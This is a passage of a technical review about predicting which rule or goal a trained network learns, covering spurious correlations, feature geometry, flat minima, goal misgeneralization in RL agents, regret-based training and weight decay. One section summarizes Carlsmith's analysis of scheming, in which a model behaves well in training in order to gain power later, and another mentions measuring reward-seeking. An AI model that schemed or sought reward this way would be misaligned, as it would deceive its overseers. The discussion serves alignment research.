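Earlier researchers could easily have missed this pattern. When Teney and colleagues pooled all ten networks and kept only the versions trained for ten passes, the falling trend disappeared. The remaining models had similar accuracy on familiar data but very different accuracy on shifted data. The team found some inverse relation between the two accuracies on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds, which pairs birds with misleading backgrounds. In these cases, someone who stops training when familiar accuracy peaks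 will discard a model that is more accurate on shifted data.

A reversed correlation is enough to produce such a trade-off. Suppose a bird's shape identifies it 90% of the time in all photographs, while its background identifies it 95% of the time in the training photographs and 5% of the time in new ones. A classifier that uses only the background will be five points more accurate than one that uses only shape on familiar photographs, but 85 points less accurate on the new ones.

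Accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data can be positively correlated across a whole test set but negatively correlated within a large part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to detect whether a chest X-ray showed a medical finding. Across the models, accuracy on familiar hospital systems had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on a new one. But within a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the new system's data, the correlation was −0.60.

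They found the subset by recording which images each model classified correctly, then using gradient descent to select the images that made the correlation as low as possible. To guard against overfitting, they measured the correlation on models not used in the selection. The correlation stayed strongly positive on random subsets and was near zero on the images that models most often misclassified, so the selected subset isn't just a collection of hard or mislabelled images.

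The overall correlation can stay positive because accuracy varies much more on the remaining 23% of images. If a model loses one point of accuracy on the large subset, it needs to gain only about 3.4 points on the rest to raise its overall accuracy. Patients in the large subset still get worse predictions. Salaudeen and colleagues report that models with higher overall accuracy did worse on patients with disorders of the lining of the lungs and on those whose X-rays showed a widened central chest.

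Searching for the worst subset will exaggerate how often ordinary users meet a negative correlation, and it requires labelled data from the new source. The size of the subset depends heavily on the dataset. In a test that moves from photographs and paintings to sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation had only 250 images, or 6%. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* attributes the whole accuracy-on-the-line pattern to benchmarks that lack harmful changes in spurious correlations. That would explain why accuracy on familiar data is a good predictor of accuracy on a new batch of similar photographs but a bad one when a spurious correlation reverses.

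### Adversarial robustness and new photographs

A developer can also measure robust accuracy with familiar images alone, by attacking them. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* found only a low correlation between robust accuracy and accuracy on new photographs. The correlation should be higher if flatter boundaries and larger margins also helped under natural shifts.

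Robust training lowers ordinary accuracy, which is part of the difficulty. Suppose the line for some new set of photographs has $m = 1$ and $b = -0.4$ (made-up values). In the curvature-penalty experiment, the ordinary ResNet-18 scored 94.9% on CIFAR-10 and the robust one scored 81.2%, so the line predicts about 89% and 69% on the new photographs. If the robust network scored 75%, it would be more robust to this shift than its CIFAR-10 accuracy predicts, but it would still be the worse choice, 14 points below the ordinary network's predicted accuracy.

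Shortcuts are another reason to expect little transfer. Adversarial training makes a network more robust to small changes to each image, but replacing a lake with a field is a large change. A network that classifies birds by their background could therefore have a wide margin and still fail when the background changes.

### Clouds of features

Chou and colleagues looked for measurements that would help in choosing between networks with about the same accuracy. They used the test described earlier, in which a network trained on CIFAR-10 keeps its features and gets a new last layer for the classes of CIFAR-100.

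Their main sweep covered five architectures: ResNet-18, VGG-19, MobileNet, EfficientNet-B0 and DenseNet-121. For each, they combined four learning rates, four weight decay levels, three random seeds and two optimizers, SGD and AdamW. Further runs used other sizes of ResNet and VGG, and small ImageNet images in place of CIFAR-100. All the networks fitted more than 99% of the training labels and had a test accuracy between 88% and 95%, yet their accuracy on the new classes varied widely.

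The measurements all come from CIFAR-10 images. Just before its last layer, a network describes each image with a list of numbers, its features, so the images of one class form a cloud of points. Besides accuracy, the team tried several kinds of rival measure:

- scores based on the network's confidence;
- simple statistics of the features, such as how many are active, how strongly they correlate, and the typical distance between two images;
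- neural collapse, which compares the spread within classes with the spread between them;
- numerical rank, the number of directions in which a cloud has more than a negligible spread;
- the participation ratio, a smoother count of those directions.

If $\lambda_i$ is a cloud's variance in direction $i$, the participation ratio is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

A cloud that spreads equally in four directions has a participation ratio of 4. If one direction holds 97% of the variance and the other three hold 1% each, the ratio is 1.06.

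Their preferred measures also take account of how the clouds lie relative to each other. Imagine projecting the clouds of $P$ classes onto a random subspace. With many dimensions, a flat boundary can still separate them, and with very few it usually can't. $N_{\text{crit}}$ is the smallest number of dimensions at which the clouds stay separable at least half the time, so a low value means that the classes are easy to separate. It depends on three properties of the clouds:

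$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P\,D}{U\,(1+R^{-2})}$$

The effective dimension $D$ is roughly the number of directions in which the clouds spread, with more weight on the points that matter most for separating the clouds. The effective radius $R$ is the size of that spread relative to how far the clouds' centres are from the origin.

The effective utility $U$ ranges from 0 to 1. It falls when a network reduces variation within a class without making the classes easier to separate. In the extreme case, every cloud shrinks to a single point and $R$ goes to zero. If $U$ stayed fixed, the formula would then give an $N_{\text{crit}}$ of zero, but separating even two points takes at least one dimension, so $U$ must go to zero too.

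With $P=2$, $D=10$, $R=1$ and $U=0.9$, $N_{\text{crit}}$ is $20/1.8$, or about 11.1. Lowering the dimension $D$ to 8 reduces it to 8.9, so the training classes become easier to separate. Lowering the utility $U$ to 0.8 raises it to 12.5, so they become harder to separate. Yet Chou and colleagues found that lower dimension and lower utility both predict worse accuracy on new classes, so how easily a network separates its training classes can't be what determines transfer.

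| Architecture | Correlation of CIFAR-10 accuracy with CIFAR-100 accuracy | Correlation of effective dimension with CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| VGG | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| MobileNet | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

The effective dimension was the best predictor for every architecture, by a wide margin for all but ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0. Utility and the participation ratio were also strong predictors. Numerical rank predicted well in most settings but failed in a few, such as VGG-19 with SGD. Neural collapse and the confidence scores were less consistent. Since the participation ratio needs only the variances of each cloud, most of the predictive power may come from simply counting the directions in which each cloud varies.

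Chou and colleagues attribute the pattern to overspecialization. A network can tell cats from trucks without representing the markings on an animal's coat, and compressing away that information makes the task easier. But a new last layer trained to tell leopards from tigers can't recover information that the frozen features have lost. Features compressed into fewer directions are simpler by most definitions, so on this account simpler features transfer worse.

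No one has tested the explanation causally, and differences in learning rate and weight decay could have affected both the clouds' dimension and transfer. The rule also applies only to networks that have learned the training task about equally well, because untrained networks have very high-dimensional clouds and generalize poorly.

These measures beat test accuracy at predicting transfer to new classes, but that result does not directly concern the decision boundary the network learned for CIFAR-10. In a test that kept the original last layer and used corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor of robustness, and the link with compression did not hold.

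### Old and new ImageNet weights

Chou and colleagues then tested their measures on models they had not trained. The software library PyTorch offers two sets of ImageNet weights for each of 20 architectures. The second set always has higher ImageNet accuracy, usually because of a newer training recipe. The team predicted that one set would transfer better than the other if both its dimension and its utility were higher by more than the measurement error, and made no prediction otherwise. They checked these predictions by fitting new last layers on nine datasets of flowers, cars, aircraft, skin lesions and other subjects.

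RegNetY-1.6GF, a mid-sized image network, illustrates what they were looking for:

| | Older weights | Newer weights |
|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 11.06 | 8.60 |
| Effective utility | 0.933 | 0.909 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 78.0% | 80.9% |
| Accuracy on car models | 53.9% | 40.6% |
| Accuracy on aircraft models | 42.8% | 25.9% |

In the paper's main result, the geometric rule was right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), while choosing the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time. The 126 comparisons cover nine datasets and 14 architectures, although the paper's text counts 15. The 37% figure matches 67 correct choices out of 180 comparisons across all 20 architectures, so the two percentages don't describe the same cases. On the 14 architectures alone, choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right slightly less often, just under a third of the time.

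Always choosing the older weights is a fairer baseline, and it requires no geometry. It would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%). The geometric rule makes a different choice for only one architecture, a Wide ResNet-50, where the newer weights had the higher dimension and utility and did better in eight of the nine tests. The geometric rule's advantage of seven comparisons comes entirely from that architecture.

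The comparisons are also far from independent. Eight of the 14 architectures are RegNets, so if one training recipe compresses their features and harms transfer, the same effect will appear eight times. For the two largest vision transformers, the rule favoured the older weights, but those weights did better on only one of nine tests for one model and four of nine for the other.

This is good evidence that a model can score better on ImageNet yet have worse features, and weaker evidence that effective dimension and utility are the right way to detect them. Other geometric measures and pairs of measures were right 62% to 76% of the time. The advantage mattered mainly while the features stayed frozen. Fine-tuning whole networks brought both sets of weights to similar accuracy, although the older ones sometimes learned faster at first.

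### Flat minima

Unlike smoothness, which concerns changes to a network's input, flatness concerns changes to its parameters. A network at a flat minimum might still have a low loss on shifted data if the shift moves the loss surface only slightly.

Two networks can compute the same function but differ in flatness. For example, a model might output $uvx$, where $u$ and $v$ are parameters. With $u=v=1$, adding 0.1 to $v$ changes the output at $x=1$ from 1 to 1.1. With $u=10$ and $v=0.1$, the same addition changes it from 1 to 2. The second model is much more sensitive to its parameters, but both compute $x$, so they have the same slopes, boundary and accuracy on any data.

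Newer definitions avoid this problem by changing each parameter in proportion to its size. Raising both parameters by 10% gives an output of 1.21 in either case. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, mainly use a worst-case version of this idea:

$$S = \max_{|\delta_k|\le\rho|w_k|} L(w+\delta) - L(w)$$

where $w$ is the list of parameters, $L$ is the loss on a batch of training examples and $\rho$ sets the size of the change. A higher $S$ means a sharper minimum.

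Some flatness measures still have the original flaw. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) examines one that uses the size of the last layer's weights. Adding the same amount to every class's score never changes a prediction, but the corresponding change in the weights can make this measure arbitrarily large. Even the common convention of fixing one class's weights at zero doubles the measure on average.

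Opazo also shows that this measure can't certify robustness to changes in the input. In the counterexample, the data are three copies of the input $x=1$, two labelled 1 and one labelled 0. The average loss is lowest when the model gives label 1 a probability of two thirds. There, the three examples' gradients with respect to the parameters cancel, but the loss on each example still has a slope. Moving the input to 0.99 raises the loss for label 1 by 0.0023, more than 210 times what the certificate's formula allows. The certificate fails because minimizing the average loss over the parameters guarantees nothing about the loss on a single input.

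Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether flatness predicts accuracy in several large collections of models. The first contained 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%. Sharpness had either almost no relation to error or a negative one, depending on whether they rescaled the networks' scores to a common size. When the relation was negative, the flattest models made the most errors on both familiar and shifted images.

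The second collection was 72 versions of CLIP, nearly all of them fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. Flatter versions consistently did worse on three shifted test sets: drawings and other renditions, sketches, and photographs chosen because they fool classifiers. Andriushchenko and colleagues trace this to the learning rate. A high learning rate tends to produce a flatter minimum, but during fine-tuning it also harms robustness by overwriting features that CLIP learned from a much larger and more varied dataset.

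The language test used 50 versions of BERT, a text model, that differed only in their random seeds. All were about equally good at judging whether one sentence follows from another on familiar text. On a test set designed to make shortcuts based on shared words fail, their error ranged from 45% to 95%. The rank correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04. If sharpness were a useful measure of differences that accuracy on familiar text misses, it should have predicted these errors.

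Flatness was a somewhat better predictor in a controlled experiment with 200 ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. Among networks trained with the same data augmentation (random alterations of the training images), flatter ones had lower test error. The relation mostly vanished when the groups were pooled, and it was even less clear on corrupted images.

The right definition of flatness may depend on the data. Andriushchenko and colleagues study a linear model whose weight on each input is a product of two parameters. With suitable scaling, average-case sharpness equals the sum of the absolute weights, while worst-case sharpness equals the largest one. The weights (1, 0, 0, 0) are therefore flatter on average than (½, ½, ½, ½), with a sum of 1 rather than 2, but sharper in the worst case, with a maximum of 1 rather than ½. Which solution predicts new data better depends on whether one input matters or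 all four do.

Later experiments also count against flatness as a general predictor of accuracy on shifted data. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) compared image networks trained with and without weight decay, data augmentation and sharpness-aware minimization, a method designed to find flat minima. The regularized networks often ended at sharper minima, even with sharpness-aware minimization, but tended to be more accurate, better calibrated and more robust to image corruption.

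The decision boundary may explain this. Mason-Williams and colleagues moved the two classes in artificial tasks closer together, so the boundary had to fit more tightly between them. The networks still classified new examples perfectly, but their minima became sharper. This agrees with Sabanayagam and colleagues' finding that the sharpest directions in parameter space are those that move a section of the boundary near the data. A sharp minimum can therefore mean either that a network has memorized its training examples or that the correct boundary leaves little room for error.

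## Which goal a reinforcement-learning agent acquires

An agent is a program that takes a series of actions in an environment such as a video game, and asking which rule it has learned means asking which goal it has acquired. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by making the actions that led to reward more likely. If two goals call for the same actions in every training level, the agent earns the same reward whichever one it pursues.

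Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separate goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of the wrong goal, from failures of capability, such as getting stuck or walking into hazards. An agent in a new environment earns little reward in either case. To tell the two apart, they ask how probable the agent's path $\tau$ would be if it came from an agent with some goal, averaged over candidate reward functions $R$ with prior weights $\eta(R)$:

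$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

They then compute the same kind of average for unoptimized programs. An agent has misgeneralized its goal if its reward is low and its paths are, on average, more probable under the first calculation. The path also carries information about which goal the agent has:

$$\eta(R \mid \tau) \propto p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

If an agent is equally likely to take a path under either of two goals, observing that path does not change the odds between them. Before the environment changes, any opinion about which of the two goals the agent has learned must therefore come from the prior, and a prior that favors simple goals is a popular choice.

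### Coins at the end of the level

The best-known example uses CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, and nothing else earns a reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The goals "reach the coin" and "go to the end" fit all of those levels equally well. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and competently went to the end.

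Counting collected coins can hide which goal an agent has acquired. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), repeated the training and found that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with randomly placed coins, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent also kept moving right when it missed a coin. Many coins lie on the agent's path, so it can collect them without aiming for them. For the same reason, Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin.

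Misgeneralization became much rarer when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and more random levels reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which training coins appeared anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, and the agent then found coins everywhere in the level. Other games need more variety. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese in a region around the upper right corner of a maze, agents kept relying on its location until the region was quite large.

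### The argument from simplicity

"Go to the end" looks simpler than "reach the coin", since an agent can follow it without recognizing coins. This suggests a general forecast, that an agent will learn the simplest goal that fits its training. The forecast depends on three premises:

1. Training favours simple functions among those that fit.
2. Goals can be ranked by simplicity.
3. The ranking that a person would give matches the network's.

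One argument that training favors simple functions is based on the number of parameters a goal constrains. If a goal constrains fewer parameters, more settings of the network implement it, so training is more likely to end at one of them. The experiments on shortcut features in classifiers also support a preference for simple functions, though its strength varied with the optimizer and the size of the initial weights.

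However, training adjusts a policy, the function from observations to actions, and a simple goal can need a complicated policy. "Win at chess" is a short goal, but no short rule for choosing moves achieves it. In CoinRun, moving right is simple both as a goal and as a policy, so the experiment can't show which kind of simplicity mattered. Langosco and colleagues also give a reason that has little to do with simplicity. A proxy goal can be denser than the intended one, meaning it gives feedback more often. An agent can move right at every step, but it reaches the coin only once.

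It isn't always clear what counts as an agent's goal. The CoinRun agents have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the two learn different proxies. The actor moves right, while the critic's predictions respond strongly to the wall at the end of the level. Anyone ranking goals would need to specify whether they mean the actor's or the critic's.

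Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* discusses simplicity arguments at length in examining whether a model might behave well in training in order to gain power later. Many different goals could motivate such scheming, including many simple ones that a training process favoring simple goals could produce. Carlsmith complains that people who make this argument are often vague about what simplicity means. It could mean the length of a program that does what the network does, which depends on the programming language, or the number of parameters the network uses. Some people also call a hypothesis simple just because they consider it likely, which makes the argument circular.

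Carlsmith finds one reason for a preference especially convincing: an algorithm that uses fewer parameters frees the rest for other work that earns reward. Estimating how much a simpler goal would save takes a few steps:

1. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model.
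2. A capable model needs those concepts anyway, to understand the world and its own training. The only extra cost of a goal is that of pointing to a concept the model already has.
3. With $2^{50}$ concepts to choose from, about a million billion, a label of 50 bits is enough to pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, the simplest goal saves at most about 50 parameters compared with a goal of average complexity.

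That is one twenty-billionth of the model. Carlsmith concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals than other models, but that the difference may be quite small.

Whether 50 parameters are negligible depends on how training selects for simplicity. They are negligible if training favors simpler goals because they free capacity. But if each extra bit of description halved the chance that training finds a function, 50 extra bits would make a goal about $10^{15}$ times less likely. Carlsmith doesn't assume that training works this way, and suspects that a theorem often cited to support this idea may have almost no content.

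Carlsmith also objects to what a very strong preference for simplicity would predict. If training always found the simplest long-term goal, and that goal happened to be "maximize hydrogen", then an agent trained only to collect gold coins could end up wanting hydrogen. Carlsmith doubts this, partly because the path training takes probably matters. One could reply that concepts prominent in training become simpler for the model to use as goals, but the intended goal is usually prominent too, so it would also become simpler.

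These estimates apply to large models that have already learned many concepts. A game-playing network that starts from random weights has none, so it has to learn to detect whatever it pursues. Researchers can use such agents to directly test the premise that people and networks rank goals alike.

### Colour, shape and colour channels

In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The obvious explanation is that colour is simpler than shape, because the agent observes colour directly but has to work out shape from several pixels.

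Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a problem with the original test. The game shrinks each picture before the agent sees it, which made the line vanish about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. They built a simpler maze with pure colours, clearly visible objects and no dead ends, and trained more than 1,000 agents. In the main experiments, 100 agents differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the training levels.

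Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, most agents still chose the gem. When the line was green, many chose it and others chose the gem. Changing only the random seed could therefore switch an agent from apparently following colour to apparently following shape, without impairing its ability to solve mazes.

The explanation lies in how the agent receives colour. A picture reaches it as three separate grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is red plus green. Against a black background, the objects look like this:

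| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | line | line |
| Yellow gem | gem | gem |
| Red line | line | nothing |
| Green line | nothing | line |

An agent that finds its goal through the red channel can't detect a green line, so it goes to the yellow gem. An agent that uses the green channel detects both objects, and the line looks the same to it as it did in training. Each agent mainly responds to something bright in one channel, but an observer would say that the first cares about colour and the second about shape.

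To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured whether each agent preferred a green line to a red one, which should reveal its channel. That preference explained 56% of the variation between agents in the choice between a yellow gem and a red line, which is good support for the channel explanation but leaves a lot unexplained. One agent preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem, so it seems to have learned something about shape as well. Agents trained on a red line against black had only one channel available, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected no misgeneralization, but these agents split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. No one has explained why.

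These results are compatible with a preference for simple functions. Detecting yellow through the red channel is about as simple as detecting it through the green one, so a preference for simplicity favors neither, and the random seed can determine which one an agent learns. But someone trying to predict the goal by choosing between "go to yellow things" and "go to lines" would not have considered the rules the agents actually used. Testing a handful of runs might also miss rare preferences. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

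### Agents with more than one goal

An agent may also have no single goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and that their choice of goal was often inexplicable. Dorn et al. tentatively suggest that subtle features of the environment determine which goal the agent follows at a given time. If so, testing an agent in one kind of level would give little evidence of which goal it would follow in another.

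The same concern applies to measurements on language models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) checks whether models aim at whatever their grader rewards, but only in coding tasks, where passing tests is a clear sign of success. A model trained heavily on code might seek reward in coding tasks but much less in conversation.

Agents' preferences can be more orderly than Dorn and colleagues found. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, and sometimes a second object in a later stage. They then had each agent choose between the objects in all 276 pairs from a set of 24. They gave each object a single score per agent, as in chess ratings, and these scores correctly predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the pairs held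 back for testing.

In these mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the yellow gem result, but this depended on the shape. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects.

Brown and Young summarize such patterns in a table $M$ of how strongly each feature affects learning. Let $\phi$ be a list that marks the colour and shape of the training object, and $\phi'$ the same for another object. If the agent starts with no preferences, training gives the other object a value of

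$$V(\phi') = c\,\frac{\phi'^\top M\,\phi}{\phi^\top M\,\phi}$$

where $c$ is a constant. In the fitted table, the entries on the diagonal are 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. With the small interactions between features included, the cross shape accounts for about 67% of the value of a red cross, while the diamond shape accounts for only 44% of the value of a red diamond. Few people would have guessed that crosses have two and a half times the weight of diamonds.

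Agents also kept earlier goals after training on a later one. A model of the agents' preferences based on both training stages predicted the preferred object 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.3% for one based only on the last stage. The first figure falls to 79.0% when Brown and Young exclude episodes where the agent reached neither object. Two agents can therefore finish training on the same task with different goals, which a forecast based only on the simplest goal for that task would miss.

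A ranking of features based on watching similar networks learn can therefore predict an agent's goal, at least in small mazes. Brown and Young used one architecture and one random seed per agent. A single table predicted most preferences across 298 agents, so the seed can't have been decisive in most of them, although it was in the choice between a green line and a yellow gem.

A behaviour can also spread without being simple, just because it tends to accompany reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that a language model's traits change during reinforcement learning according to the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In that equation, a trait becomes more common if individuals that have it leave more offspring, and here reward takes the place of offspring. Their estimates closely tracked models' traits during training, including traits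 the reward did not target. In CoinRun, attempts in which the agent went right were more likely to end at the coin, which would be enough to make going right more common.

### Choosing levels by regret

If a proxy spreads because it accompanies reward, one remedy is to train on levels where the two come apart. This leaves the network's preference for simplicity alone. Random sampling may produce too few such levels, so Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, let an adversary look for them. The adversary picks levels with high regret, which is the gap between the best possible return in a level $\theta$ and the return that the agent's policy $\pi$ achieves:

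$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Regret works better here than low return. An adversary that looked for low returns could fill training with unsolvable mazes, but those mazes have zero regret.

Suppose a mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages at least 0.99, and one that goes to the cheese averages 1. If training stops within 0.02 of the best average, it may produce either mouse. But if an adversary chooses only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the first mouse has a regret (the shortfall from the best possible reward) of up to 1, and the second has none.

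Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of each half of this example. A level is distinguishing if pursuing the proxy there can reduce the true return by at least a set amount, and $\alpha$ is the share of such levels in training. With returns between 0 and 1, ordinary training that stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return can produce a policy that fully pursues the proxy whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. But a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on *any* mixture of the available levels. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every mixture, including the one used after training.

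Neither theorem assumes anything about which goals are simple. The first therefore shows that misgeneralization is possible but not how likely it is, and the second holds even if the network is strongly biased toward the proxy.

The team tested this in three grid worlds, with $\alpha$ from 0.001% to 10%. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, and the proxy goal was to reach the dish. In the third, the agent collected keys to open chests, and most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. Agents trained in the ordinary way on randomly drawn levels misgeneralized until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in the corner and chest tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun therefore does not apply to every task.

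Regret-based training usually needed fewer distinguishing levels. One method, PLR, stores high-regret levels and replays them. Another, ACCEL, also edits stored levels to make similar ones. In the corner task, every regret-based method generalized correctly with 1% distinguishing levels. ACCEL with exact regret values was the best combination and did well in all three tasks even at 0.001%.

Calculating regret exactly requires solving every level, which is rarely possible outside small grids. The practical alternative is to use the highest return the agent has achieved in a level as the best possible one. With keys and chests, ACCEL did worse with this estimate than ordinary training. When chests are scarce, an agent seldom earns a high return by luck, so the estimated regret is small and the adversary doesn't select the levels that matter. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised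 Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) is one recent attempt to estimate regret better.

The adversary also needs access to levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. When the training distribution contained none, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them. An advantage over remedies that require a list of shortcuts is that the designer doesn't have to know what the proxy is. But the reward must also be correct in the unusual levels. In the maze with the yellow gem and the red line, someone would still have to decide which object the agent should have reached.

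## Whether regularization and readable structure make a learned rule predictable

If two rules agree on every available level and example, a developer can only predict which one a model has learned. Regularization could help by narrowing the range of rules that training produces, so that the developer could predict the rule from the training recipe alone. Readable structure could instead let an observer identify the rule by inspecting the trained model. A regularizer might lead every model to the same rule without making any of them readable, and readable models might still learn different rules from run to run.

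### Brackets that fit two rules

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to label strings of up to 40 brackets as true or false. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$. Two rules fit the training data:

- The counting rule labels a string true if $o(n) = c(n)$.
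- The nesting rule also requires $o(j) \ge c(j)$ at every position $j$, so that no bracket closes before one has opened.

Half of the training strings satisfy both rules and half satisfy neither. The rules disagree on a string such as `())(()`:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| $o(j) - c(j)$ | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

There are three brackets of each kind, so the counting rule gives true. The running total drops below zero at the third position, so the nesting rule gives false. The test set has 1,000 strings on which the rules disagree in this way, and a model's score is the share it labels false. A model that always follows the nesting rule scores 100%, and one that always follows the counting rule scores 0%.

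The transformers had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and weight decay of 0, 0.001 or 0.01. For each of the 18 combinations, the team trained 15 models that differed only in their starting weights and the order of the training data. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings.

On the new strings, the models formed three clusters. One followed the counting rule and another leaned towards the nesting rule. The third, with 18 models, labelled a string true if its first bracket was an opening one and false otherwise, which gives a score of about 55%. These models can't have used that rule on familiar strings, because it mislabels half of the false ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the models picked up this rule early in training and later learned to suppress it only on familiar data. Someone who expected either counting or nesting would have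 missed this third rule, much as observers of the maze agents missed the colour channels.

The clusters are less distinct than this description suggests. Sixty-six models labelled every test string true, but only 28 labelled at least 90% of them false, and only three labelled them all false. Of the 180 models with two or three layers, 147 scored above zero and below 90%. Li and colleagues' description of rule-following as all or nothing fits the counting models much better than the nesting ones.

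### The effect of weight decay

Weight decay narrowed the range of behaviour. Of the 30 one-layer models trained without it, 18 used the first bracket, whereas all 60 trained with it used the counting rule. Two-layer models already tended towards nesting, and weight decay made this more reliable, with all of them favouring nesting at the stronger setting. In three-layer models, weight decay increased the preference for counting, but their scores still varied greatly.

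The same penalty therefore favoured counting in one- and three-layer models and nesting in two-layer models. The counting rule is shorter to describe, so a forecast that regularization selects the simplest rule would have been wrong for the two-layer models. Weight decay penalizes large parameters, not long descriptions, and how large a rule's parameters need to be presumably depends on the architecture. Defining the simplest rule as the one weight decay favours would make the forecast circular.

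Scores also still depended on chance. Changing only the starting weights or the order of the data often moved them by at least 10 points, and in the most extreme case by more than 90.

When weight decay is applied can matter as much as whether it is applied. In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026), transformers trained for 20,000 steps without weight decay had an out-of-distribution accuracy of 15%, which is chance. Applying weight decay only in the first 5,000 steps made no difference, but applying it only in the next 5,000 raised accuracy to 93%, about the same as weaker weight decay throughout (91%). Each figure is an average of three runs.

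*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) instead varied the strength of weight decay in models learning modular arithmetic. With too little weight decay, the models memorized their training examples. With more, nearly all of them eventually generalized, but at a very high setting their attention heads became identical and training collapsed. Both papers give good evidence that weight decay can determine whether a model memorizes or finds a general rule. Neither addresses the harder problem of predicting which of two general rules a model will find.

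### Attention heads that track nesting

An attention head gives each symbol in the string a weight that determines how much the symbol contributes to the head's output. Li and colleagues examined these weights at the end-of-string marker, where the model produces its label. They call a position a violation if $o(j) < c(j)$, which in `())(()` is true only of the third bracket. A head tracks nesting on a string if some threshold on its weights separates the violations from the other positions. A head counts as hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position.

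There were two main types:

- A violation-detecting head always gives more weight to the violations, so in `())(()` it favours the third bracket.
- A sign-matching head favours violations only if the string ends on one, as `())` does. The string `())(()` ends with a running total of zero, so this head favours the other five brackets.

Among the models with a hierarchical head on familiar strings, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type, and 8% had both. No one-layer model had either type or learned nesting.

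Among the two- and three-layer models, 96% of those with a hierarchical head labelled more than half of the new strings false. Of all the models that did so, 68% had the head. Most two-layer models favoured nesting anyway, so the 96% partly reflects that base rate. Li and colleagues therefore also report the probability that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect forecast.

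| Information used in the forecast | Random held-out models | Models from an unseen setting |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a hierarchical head is present | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

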